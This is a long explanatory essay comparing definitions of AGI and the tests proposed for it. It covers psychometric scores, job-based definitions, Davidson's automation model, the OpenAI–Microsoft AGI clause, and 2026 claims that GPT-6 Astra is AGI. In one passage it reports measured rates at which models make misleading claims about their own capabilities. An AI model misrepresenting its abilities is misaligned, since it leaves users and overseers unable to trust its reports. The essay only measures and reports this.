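The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skills on unknown tasks, rather than the number of skills it has. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) adopts this view. Two programs might play a new board game equally well, one after fifty practice games and the other after fifty million. They would share a square on the grid of levels, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent.

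This matters for a system that has to do a job its developers never anticipated. Chollet's ARC puzzles therefore use unfamiliar problems, and the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts agents in strange environments without instructions. But according to AGI Society, ARC Prize, which runs the tests, cautions that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

The other schemes treat learning as one ability among many. In Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, it is one of ten "faculties". Eight are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once.

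Evaluators would first give the AI a wide range of private tasks that an independent body has checked. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large sample of people and calculate what percentage of them the AI beats on each faculty. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness, while one above the median on all ten can match at least half the sample on every faculty. The scores are reported separately rather than added together, so a zero on any faculty remains visible.

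Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with three hypothetical systems but don't score any real ones. When Google announced the framework in March 2026, it also announced a public contest to build tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, because good ones were missing.

### Which people to compare with

The same machine can pass or fail depending on which people it is compared with. For example, most American adults can't translate from Hungarian, so even a poor translation program would beat about 99% of a representative sample of them, but it might rank last among professional translators.

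For Level 2 and above, Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Todd prefers to compare systems with skilled people, because employers don't choose people at random for most jobs.

That is a good reason if the question is whether AI could do people's jobs. But few people, if any, are as good as the median professional at translation, tax law, chemistry and most other cognitive work, so an AI that met the 50th-percentile threshold for Competent AGI would have far more breadth than any individual. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this by comparing AI with one well-educated person rather than with the combined skills of all well-educated people. A full score is still demanding, since many graduates would lose points on calculus.

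Someone who agreed with Legg about the technology, but compared AI with skilled professionals rather than most people, should expect AGI later than 2028, Legg's date for "minimal AGI".

### Whether tools count

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage partly because the test disables external tools. The online critique *a bad definition of agi* objects to this rule and calls the resulting zero unsurprising. It also distinguishes the claim that some AGIs would score 100% from the claim that all of them would; an AGI that relied on excellent notes, for example, might never score 100%.

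Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". For instance, a model can reread a long record of past conversations or search a database for facts it can't reliably recall. They argue that rereading becomes computationally demanding and eventually fails on work that takes weeks, and that looking things up isn't the same as learning from experience.

Both sides have a point, but their disagreement affects only 14 points of GPT-5's score. It would reach 71% if graders allowed tools and gave it full marks for memory storage and for avoiding invented facts. Most of the other missing points are for vision, hearing, speed and working memory.

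Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the human participants the same tools. They admit that, for example, a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if the AI can search the internet. The score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and its task. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another.

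Some people reply that today's models already have the raw intelligence for AGI and just need better software around them. Todd answers that building this software is a large part of the challenge, so we don't have AGI until somebody has done it. That seems right for dating a milestone, because forecasts should be about when a working system will exist, whichever part is finished last.

### Whether human psychology is the right checklist

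*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the psychological approach with a century of test construction and a clearly defined comparison group, but adds that the theory's long history doesn't justify the newer decisions about how to adapt the tests to AI and weight them.

The ten abilities are a selection. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of sixteen broad abilities from the theory, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical abilities. They also count storing and retrieving memories separately, whereas the older list combines them.Neither combining these two nor dropping speed changes GPT-5's score of 57% much. Combining them and weighting the resulting nine abilities equally raises it to 61%. Dropping speed instead, which Burnell and colleagues exclude from their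 faculties because it partly depends on hardware, raises it to 60%.

A more serious worry is that tests made for people may not mean the same thing for machines. In people, abilities tend to go together, so a few short tests reveal a lot about what else someone can do. An examiner can safely assume that a student with full marks in calculus remembers yesterday's lesson, but GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories. Morris and colleagues want researchers to check that psychological tests are valid for computers before using them.

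AI systems also have abilities that no checklist of human abilities would include. Burnell and colleagues mention perceiving the world by lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and expect others to emerge. They call their list a starting point for this reason.

### Why a high score need not predict economic effect

Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't directly predict automation. It leaves out physical work and specialised professional know-how, and its weights have little to do with what employers pay for. For example, planning and drawing circles quickly with a mouse are each worth one point.

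The score also stops rising at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics in 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That model couldn't score higher than GPT-5 in mathematics, although its work might be worth far more to science.

Test performance can also overstate how useful a system is in practice. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator Dall-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people, but thought it might be only Competent in ordinary use because many users struggled to write good prompts. Conversely, a narrow product can make billions, as Hendrycks and colleagues observe of the iPhone.

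Burnell and colleagues expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long projects, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with people. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test how closely each faculty relates to performance on real tasks.

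## Defining AGI by the paid work it can do

A test of separate mental abilities gives only indirect evidence of whether an AI system could do a person's job, so some people define AGI by the jobs it can do. This definition falls between the ability tests and Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Because it refers to the economy, it favours the skills that employers pay for, but an AI could meet most versions of it before the economy had changed at all.

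The best-known version is in OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, where AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company also made a promise that depends on what counts as AGI. If another safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which means a median date less than two years away.

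OpenAI's wording has varied. *The OpenAI Mission*, by two of the company's founders, Brockman and Sutskever, refers to "automated systems" instead of highly autonomous ones. Automated systems aren't necessarily autonomous; a car factory is full of automated machines that need constant supervision. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work. *Our principles*, by chief executive Altman (2026), restates the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but doesn't define AGI, though Brockman was still using the Charter definition that year.

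### What OpenAI's definition leaves open

The Charter definition requires autonomy, superiority to humans and breadth. OpenAI didn't specify how much autonomy is enough. If an AI prepares a company's accounts overnight and an accountant spends an hour checking them, the AI has done most of the work alone, but the company still needs the accountant. METR partly settles this by requiring AGI to automate nearly all work that isn't physical, and to do it as well as experts would, even on complicated projects that take months.

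The Charter definition requires AI to "outperform humans" but sets no limit on cost, unlike Karnofsky's condition about jobs and the survey milestones for automating tasks and occupations. An AI that writes slightly better advertisements than a copywriter at ten times the price outperforms the copywriter, but no agency would use it. It is also unclear whether the humans may use AI. A lawyer with a good AI assistant might keep outperforming the assistant alone for years after the assistant had overtaken lawyers who work without one.

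"Most economically valuable work" is the hardest part of the definition to pin down, because "most" could refer to jobs or to wages. Imagine an economy of 100 workers, in which 60 do manual work for $20,000 a year and 40 do office work for $80,000. An AI that outperforms every office worker but no manual worker covers 40% of the jobs and 73% of the wages, so it is AGI only if "most" refers to wages. Forecasters who include manual work also have to predict progress in robotics, which will probably give them a later date.

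The definition also depends on which year's work we count. If the list of jobs keeps changing with the economy, AI may never be able to do "most" of the work. Once AI makes translation almost free, for instance, translation accounts for a smaller share of the economy's value, and the work that people still do accounts for more. A fixed list avoids this problem but can make the test too easy. Machines can now do most of the work that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, but nobody considers farm machinery AGI.

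### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed a similar standard in 2005. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes at length his proposal for an "employment test", which AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The test measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson's sample includes paralegals, programmers and geographers, but also dishwashers, roofers' helpers and home health aides, so an AI that could do every office job would still be far from passing.

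Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that this was far too difficult. His reply was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" Humans do all of those jobs, so this is a fair answer to anyone who uses the term "human-level", but it doesn't show that jobs such as dishwashing have much to do with intelligence.

According to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), Nilsson first required programs to actually perform the jobs, but later decided that being able to automate them was enough. Part of his reason was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as making buggy whips did. The Charter definition is also most naturally read as being about capability.

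MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, suggested running the test by listing economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. MIRI admitted this was a little unfair, because probably no human could pass every exam. But many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and an AGI should be able to learn much faster.

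Exams are a convenient but not very good substitute for work. A law graduate who has passed the bar exam may still be unready to run a trial. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* also favours testing the ability to do useful work. In the older Turing test, a program tries to pass for a person in conversation, and the paper recounts that programs in a real competition needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges. Tests on real projects that clients have paid for, like those in the Remote Labor Index, are harder to pass with such tricks.

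Even a perfect test of job performance might not measure generality, because engineers can automate a job by narrow means. MIRI observed that an AI scientist in the 1960s might have taken a self-driving car as proof of AGI, but Google's car relied on what MIRI called "cheats", such as mapping almost every road in advance. A thousand specialised programs could pass a thousand vocational exams in the same way. They would still be useful to employers filling those jobs, but they would be no help with a new occupation.

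### The drop-in remote worker

In "From GPT-4 to AGI", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a "drop-in remote worker", a more concrete picture of AI that can take over jobs. A company would take on this AI agent much as it takes on a new employee. The agent would learn how the company works, message its colleagues, use the same software, and work on its own for weeks to finish a large project.

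Aschenbrenner thought GPT-4 was already clever enough for a good part of many people's jobs, but lacked three things, including the ability to use a computer as a person does and background knowledge of the employer. Because it lacked that knowledge, he compared it to a bright new recruit five minutes after arriving, who would be much more useful a month later.

The remaining obstacle was how long a model could think. AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens, or a few minutes' thought, before becoming incoherent. A million tokens would be about 167 hours, or four weeks of full-time work. By late 2026, AI agents could use computers and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is a large advance on GPT-4,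 but a day of programming is still only a small part of what Aschenbrenner had in mind.

He also expected the economic value of AI to rise abruptly, an effect he called a "sonic boom". Weaker models are awkward to use because companies have to rearrange their work around them, but a drop-in worker could fit in without those changes. If it arrived before companies had finished adapting to the weaker models, the benefits to them might quickly go from modest to very large.

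This is a good reason not to assume that AI with modest effects today must be far from AGI. But the argument depends on the drop-in worker being easy to adopt. A bank might trust a new employee with customers' accounts after a month and still refuse to trust an AI that did equally well. Companies already find enough uses for today's models to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on them, which would also make any later jump smaller.

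Aschenbrenner wrote that "we are on course for AGI by 2027", with wide error bars. He meant AI that could do essentially all jobs that people can do remotely, and he complained that others were lowering the standard to a very good chatbot. His standard is still less demanding than Nilsson's because it excludes physical jobs such as dishwasher and roofer's helper, and he accepted that robotics might take longer. He also thought that regulation could slow the spread of AI in medicine and law, so someone could agree with his forecast and still expect most hospitals to change little by 2028.

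### From 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy used a scale instead of a single threshold. Davidson asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted each task by its economic value in 2020, so the set of tasks stays fixed and the percentages measure economic value rather than the number of job titles.

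Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the human brain does. For a plumber, this includes looking at a leak and deciding how to mend it, but not turning the wrench. The 20% could therefore include parts of many jobs without including all of any one job.

An AI can do a task "readily" only if adapting to the AI would be profitable and possible within a year. Suppose an AI can assess insurance claims accurately in a demonstration. It can't readily do the task if the insurer would have to spend more on new software than it would save, or would need three years to put its records in order. But if the change would pay for itself and take six months, the task counts even if the insurer never adapts.

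Davidson also distinguished performing a task from automating it. An AI can perform a task if a single copy does it well enough. Automating the task also requires enough computing power to run copies in place of everyone who does it. In Davidson's model, this additional requirement rarely caused much delay.

Davidson described the choice of 20% as fairly arbitrary. A single success such as driving could be enough to reach 5%, while AI that reached 50% might already be close to transforming the economy. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it paid for human labour, so automating 20% of that labour would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. An AI at the bottom of his scale would already be extremely useful.

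Davidson estimated the distance between the two points in "effective compute", the amount of computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Doing twice as many calculations doubles effective compute, and so does using methods that need half as many. His best guess was that AI able to do 100% of the tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20%. He considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

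The evidence for this figure was thin, as Davidson acknowledged. He guessed that getting from 20% to 100% might take two more improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, so two such steps would multiply training compute by 90,000. A comparison with human brains gave a smaller gap. A brain 10% larger goes with about five extra IQ points, so, "extrapolating heroically", one ten times larger would add about 120 points, enough to cover the gap. A model ten times the size might need 100 times the training compute. But this comparison treats intelligence as a single quantity. If AI is much better at some tasks than others, it could reach 20% by doing the easy ones and remain far from 100%.

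Davidson then estimated how quickly developers could cross the gap. If effective compute grew about threefold each year, it would take eight years to grow 10,000-fold. A fuller model gave about twelve years if AI did nothing to speed up its own development, and about five years if it did. When Davidson ran the model many times with different assumptions, the median was about three years. His own estimate was also three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years.

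These numbers reflect expectations in 2023. The model's median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than that of the older model Davidson built on, though both used the same estimates of how much compute AGI would require. Davidson also assumed that investors would "wake up" and greatly increase their spending once AI could readily automate a few per cent of tasks. At the time, investment in AI software and hardware was in the tens of billions of dollars a year. Investors have since greatly increased their spending. OpenAI (2025), for example, announced that it had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft alone.

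It is much harder to say whether AI has reached 20%. In 2023 Davidson inferred from the size of the AI market that the figure was below 1%, because automating even 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $500 billion a year to world output. The leading AI companies' combined revenue was still well below that in late 2026. But this inference has become less reliable, because Davidson's definition gives businesses a year to adapt and better models now appear every few months, so revenue mostly reflects what businesses do with older ones. Davidson had warned that the percentage would be hard to measure. Unless we know when AI reaches 20%, we can't test the forecast that going from there to 100% will take three years.

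### Nadella's test of 10% growth

Some people distrust any claim about what AI could do until its effects appear in the economy. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, took this view in a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He dismissed companies' announcements that they had reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10%. He also mentioned 5% growth, after inflation, for developed countries. He reasoned that people who compare AI to the industrial revolution should expect similar growth.

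This is the source of the 10% threshold that METR lists among definitions of AGI, although it is much closer to a definition of transformative AI. The threshold is also harder to meet than Nadella's comparison with the industrial revolution suggests. On Muehlhauser's figures, world output per person grew by less than 1% a year between 1800 and 1850, so the industrial revolution would not have met it.

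An AI could also reach Davidson's 20% without coming near 10% growth. Such an AI might raise annual world output by $10 trillion, or about a tenth, but that increase would happen only once. If companies took ten years to adopt the AI fully, it would add about one percentage point to annual growth over that period, taking it from 3% to perhaps 4%. To keep growth at 10%, the world would need a gain of about a tenth every year. This could happen if AI kept improving quickly and companies kept up with it, but Nadella himself expected changing the way companies work to be "a real challenge".

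OpenAI's *AI for human agency* also predicts that AI will make double-digit GDP growth possible, but as a result of using AI well, not as part of its definition of AGI. It calls the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it the "capability overhang". AGI as the Charter defines it could arrive while this gap was still enormous, whereas most of the gap would have to close before AI could meet Nadella's test.

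### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI agreed to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The definition in OpenAI's Charter was too vague to settle when that had happened, because lawyers could dispute what "most economically valuable work" means.

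OpenAI and Microsoft chose a financial threshold instead. In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate" enough profit to pay Microsoft and the other early investors the most they could be owed, about $100 billion in total. The threshold seemed a long way off, since OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

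This makes some sense for a contract. The early investors had agreed to limits on their returns, and the threshold protected Microsoft's rights until OpenAI could pay what it owed. But profits are a poor measure of generality. A program that only chose advertisements could earn $100 billion if enough people used it for long enough, while a system that could do every office job might earn very little if competitors sold similar systems at cost.

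Profits are no better as a measure of transformation. A total of $100 billion is about 0.1% of what the world produces in a year, and the reported threshold set no deadline for OpenAI to earn it. AI could also transform the economy while OpenAI's profits stayed modest, if most of the benefits went to AI's users. Nadella expected the big winners to be the businesses that use AI, not the technology companies that supply it.

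The phrase "ability to generate" also brought back much of the vagueness that the number was supposed to remove, because somebody has to predict what a new system will earn instead of adding up profits a company has already made.

In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified such a claim or until 2030, whichever came first, and OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified the claim. A wrong verdict would have harmed Microsoft less than under the original clause, because Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032 even if they were AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that the companies had published no clear definition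 of AGI, no criteria and no names of panel members.

The arrangement lasted six months. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that its revenue payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement didn't mention AGI, but Willison took those words to mean that the clause was no longer in force, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report, also linked them to the clause. Neither company's payments or rights would now depend on whether OpenAI had built AGI.

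Amazon's February 2026 agreement to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI may have been another contract of this kind. Amazon promised $15 billion immediately and the rest later. PYMNTS's *Amazon’s $50 Billion OpenAI Investment Could Hinge on AGI* relayed a report that the later payment might depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI. GeekWire's *Filings* found that the published contract included a milestone that would force Amazon to pay, but the companies had redacted it. Altman said that OpenAI was no longer making deals "that stop when AGI gets reached", which doesn't rule out a deal that pays out at AGI.

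Citing the Financial Times, 张 reports in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* that Amazon had paid the remaining $35 billion by the end of July, although OpenAI had neither gone public nor reached the technical milestone. Amazon was persuaded by the new agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which left Amazon free to sell OpenAI computing power.

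## The case that AGI already exists, and the replies

In September 2026, five months after OpenAI and Microsoft stopped tying their payments to AGI, OpenAI's president suggested that AGI had arrived. Two prominent computer scientists had already claimed this in 2023, and four academics did so in *Nature* in February 2026. Their arguments concern different models and rely on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

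### Breadth without much skill

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that ChatGPT and its rivals invented citations and got simple sums wrong. But they compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was far slower and less reliable than today's computers, but it was still a general-purpose computer.

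The essay listed five kinds of breadth. The models could discuss any topic that people write about online, do many kinds of task, converse in dozens of languages, and in some cases handle images and sound. The fifth kind, "instructability", matters most to the argument. A user can describe a new task, or give a few examples of it, and the model will attempt it. One example is a made-up word game in which the player must find pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. A narrow system can do only the tasks its engineers planned for, even if they planned for several.

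Agüera y Arcas has since told Musser that language may be an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability, because a model has to learn a great deal about the world as well as grammar to predict the next word well. In human brains, language is separate enough from other abilities that people can lose it through brain damage and still play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models have no such clean separation.

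In their reply, *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis accused the pair of moving the goalposts. Marcus's earlier criteria for AGI, drawn up after consulting Goertzel and Legg, included reliability, and the models of 2023 couldn't reliably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess. Marcus and Davis also denied that unexpected uses make a technology generally intelligent. For example, the World Wide Web isn't considered AGI, even though physicists built it to share papers and it turned out to be good for shopping too.

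The comparison with the web is weak, because programmers had to build the shops, whereas a user can give a language model a new task just by describing it. The complaint about reliability is stronger. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that the models were competent at "pretty much any information task" that people can do in words and that has a measurable result, which was an exaggeration in 2023. But their main point was about the breadth of the models' abilities, and the complaint is only about skill. Someone who uses "AGI" to mean only the opposite of narrow AI can therefore accept the complaint and still conclude that AGI already exists.

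### Judging machines as we judge people

The *Nature* essay, by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, starts from the evidence we accept for intelligence in other people. We infer that people understand from their conversation and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the conclusion that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates", and the four academics want to apply the same rule to machines.

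Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest tier is adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment at UC San Diego, judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans as human. The second tier is expert performance, which includes winning gold medals in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues argued that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to demand the third because hardly any human reaches it.

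Much of the essay consists of replies to objections, and some are more convincing than others.

One objection is that language models have no goals of their own. Chen and colleagues reply by comparing them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, thought this reply far too hasty. He considered it at least plausible that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in new situations and adapt as it pursues them, and he thought Chen and colleagues had merely assumed otherwise.

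Another objection is that the models have no bodies. The essay replies that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that people would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio. Daniel Story, another commenter, pointed out that the essay starts from the common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later calls it "an anthropocentric bias" to require the tasks that involve movement. A definition that refers to human tasks is already anthropocentric. Still, "almost all" allows exceptions, so this inconsistency defeats the essay's argument only if moving a body makes up a large part of human thinking.

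Chen and colleagues respond to the objection that language models invent facts by pointing out that people have false memories too. A commenter replied that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of their answers are shaky, while a language model's errors are unpredictable. Researchers can test whether a model can identify its own shaky answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September model, reports results from a related test of how often a model makes misleading claims about its own capabilities. Astra scored 4.2% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 12.2%, where lower is better. But a model that describes its abilities more accurately may still be unable to identify which of its other answers are wrong.

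Models also need vastly more text than a child does to learn a language. The essay argues that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. That works if we are asking what a system can do now, but not if we define intelligence, as Chollet does, by how efficiently a system learns. Joscha Bach, one of the AGI pioneers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, have read far less, and learn and reason much better. No human meets that standard, which is the kind of unfairness Chen and colleagues complain about. A more reasonable standard would be for AI to learn roughly as efficiently as people do.

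The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejected the essay's premise about evidence, arguing that good answers are not enough to show intelligence. In principle, an enormous look-up table could contain a good reply to anything a person might type, but nobody would think the table intelligent. We credit other people with intelligence partly because we know that they produce their answers in much the same way as we do, and we don't know that about a computer.

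This is logically right, but it is weaker as an argument about actual models, because somebody has to put the answers in a look-up table, and nobody could have put in a proof that no one had yet found. Maudlin added that language models show an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already called objections like this "prescriptive", because they require a system to work in a certain way as well as pass the test. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes the related argument that higher benchmark scores are no evidence that a model meets the structural requirements of general intelligence. People who hold such views can accept any forecast of what AI will be able to do and still deny that it will be AGI.

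### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra, which the company released on 3 September 2026, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and recalled that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise.

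Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said more bluntly that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported the statement a few days after the launch. It was Huang's second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors of the kind Nvidia sells.

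A financial interest doesn't make a claim false, and Brockman and Huang did have a remarkable new model. But AGI Society found that neither had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, so they gave no argument that can be assessed as the two essays can. OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

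### What Astra's scores measure

Brockman emphasized ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out what each action does and what the goal is, then reach it, preferably in few moves. Earlier in 2026 the best models could barely play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's.

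Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from the same model with different kinds of memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories instead of losing them.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra's release, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol played without these features. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. Turning on the two features raised the model's score on the public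 games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Astra's higher score, 99.9%, seems the fairer one for a comparison with people. Preserving a player's reasoning doesn't tell the player how to win, and human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in its headline, and treats the gap between Astra's scores as a reason to distrust the higher one.

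The lower score still matters because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, where success depends partly on deciding what is worth writing down. Astra's standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much it reasoned. Preserving its memory helped far more than extra reasoning did, keeping every score at or above 96.7%.

Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of moves among those who completed each level. Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. On this narrow measure, it learns from experience at least as efficiently as people do. But counting moves leaves out how much text and computing power models consume, which was Bach's complaint, and the 99.9% run alone cost nearly $19,000.

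Even so, ARC Prize is "not claiming that it is AGI", and has warned that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test measures only one part of general intelligence.

Astra's other results are less even. These are some of the scores that OpenAI published at launch, with those of its previous model and of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1:

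| Test | Area | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% | 65.7% | not given |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Academic questions | 57.2% | not given | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |

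A model that gets nearly everything right on FrontierMath but scores 41.4% on AutomationBench has jagged capabilities. The model's AutomationBench score is more than double its predecessor's, so the weakness may not last. But the weakness makes it hard to argue that the model meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work.

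The table also makes it difficult to see why the AGI era should begin with Astra. Fable 5.1, its main rival, was close behind on coding and ahead on the academic questions. If Astra's overall ability makes it AGI, Fable 5.1 is probably AGI too.

The most spectacular result of that month was OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model found it, and that Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. The solution is evidence of what AI can do, but a claim about Astra has to rest on what Astra has done. AGI Society also compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests, going back to Turing's. For some, it could cite only earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly evaluated Astra on others.

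### Long projects and new experience

Another argument that AGI already exists relies on what people used to expect of it. *AGI is Here*, an online post from February 2026, says that in 2018 its author would have required AGI to be able to think, plan, pursue goals and make a meaningful attempt at most human tasks. The post judges that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 had done enough to count as "minimum viable AGI". A commenter replied that these models were best at coding, which their developers had concentrated on, and much less competent at other tasks.

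Todd concluded that models of the same generation were not AGI. He compared them with people skilled at each task, though a lower standard would have been enough for his main examples, which were things almost any human did better. Several of those examples no longer hold for later models.

Todd wrote that the best models couldn't beat children at Pokémon and often failed at simple web navigation. By July, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had completed Pokémon FireRed using only the images on the screen. The claim about web navigation no longer fairly describes a model that scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0.

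Novel research was another of his examples, and AI has since contributed to it in mathematics. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra then helped bring it down to 186. Astra also improved part of a result on unusually large gaps that had stood for over 80 years.

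This makes it harder to accept what Ben Goertzel told Musser after using Astra, that the model lacks a creative spark. He found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. That comparison already holds the model to an expert's standard. Astra seems to have some creativity if that means finding a proof that experts had missed, but better bounds on prime gaps don't show whether it can invent a new field or a new way of seeing a problem.

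Todd's other examples have held up better. They include managing a project for more than a couple of days, such as finding and supervising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and dealing with people who are trying to cheat you. None of the scores above comes from a test of such tasks. Decorating a bathroom takes weeks, the contractor may not turn up, and there is no score after each decision.

He also doubted that models could learn from more experience than fits in their context (the text they can take into account at once), which he estimated at about a week's worth. Brockman answered in the Stratechery interview that it makes no difference whether a system stores memories inside the model or writes them in a scratchpad, so long as it learns and adapts. He said that writing things down had worked far better than OpenAI expected. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can now keep notes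 during a long job and search its earlier work.

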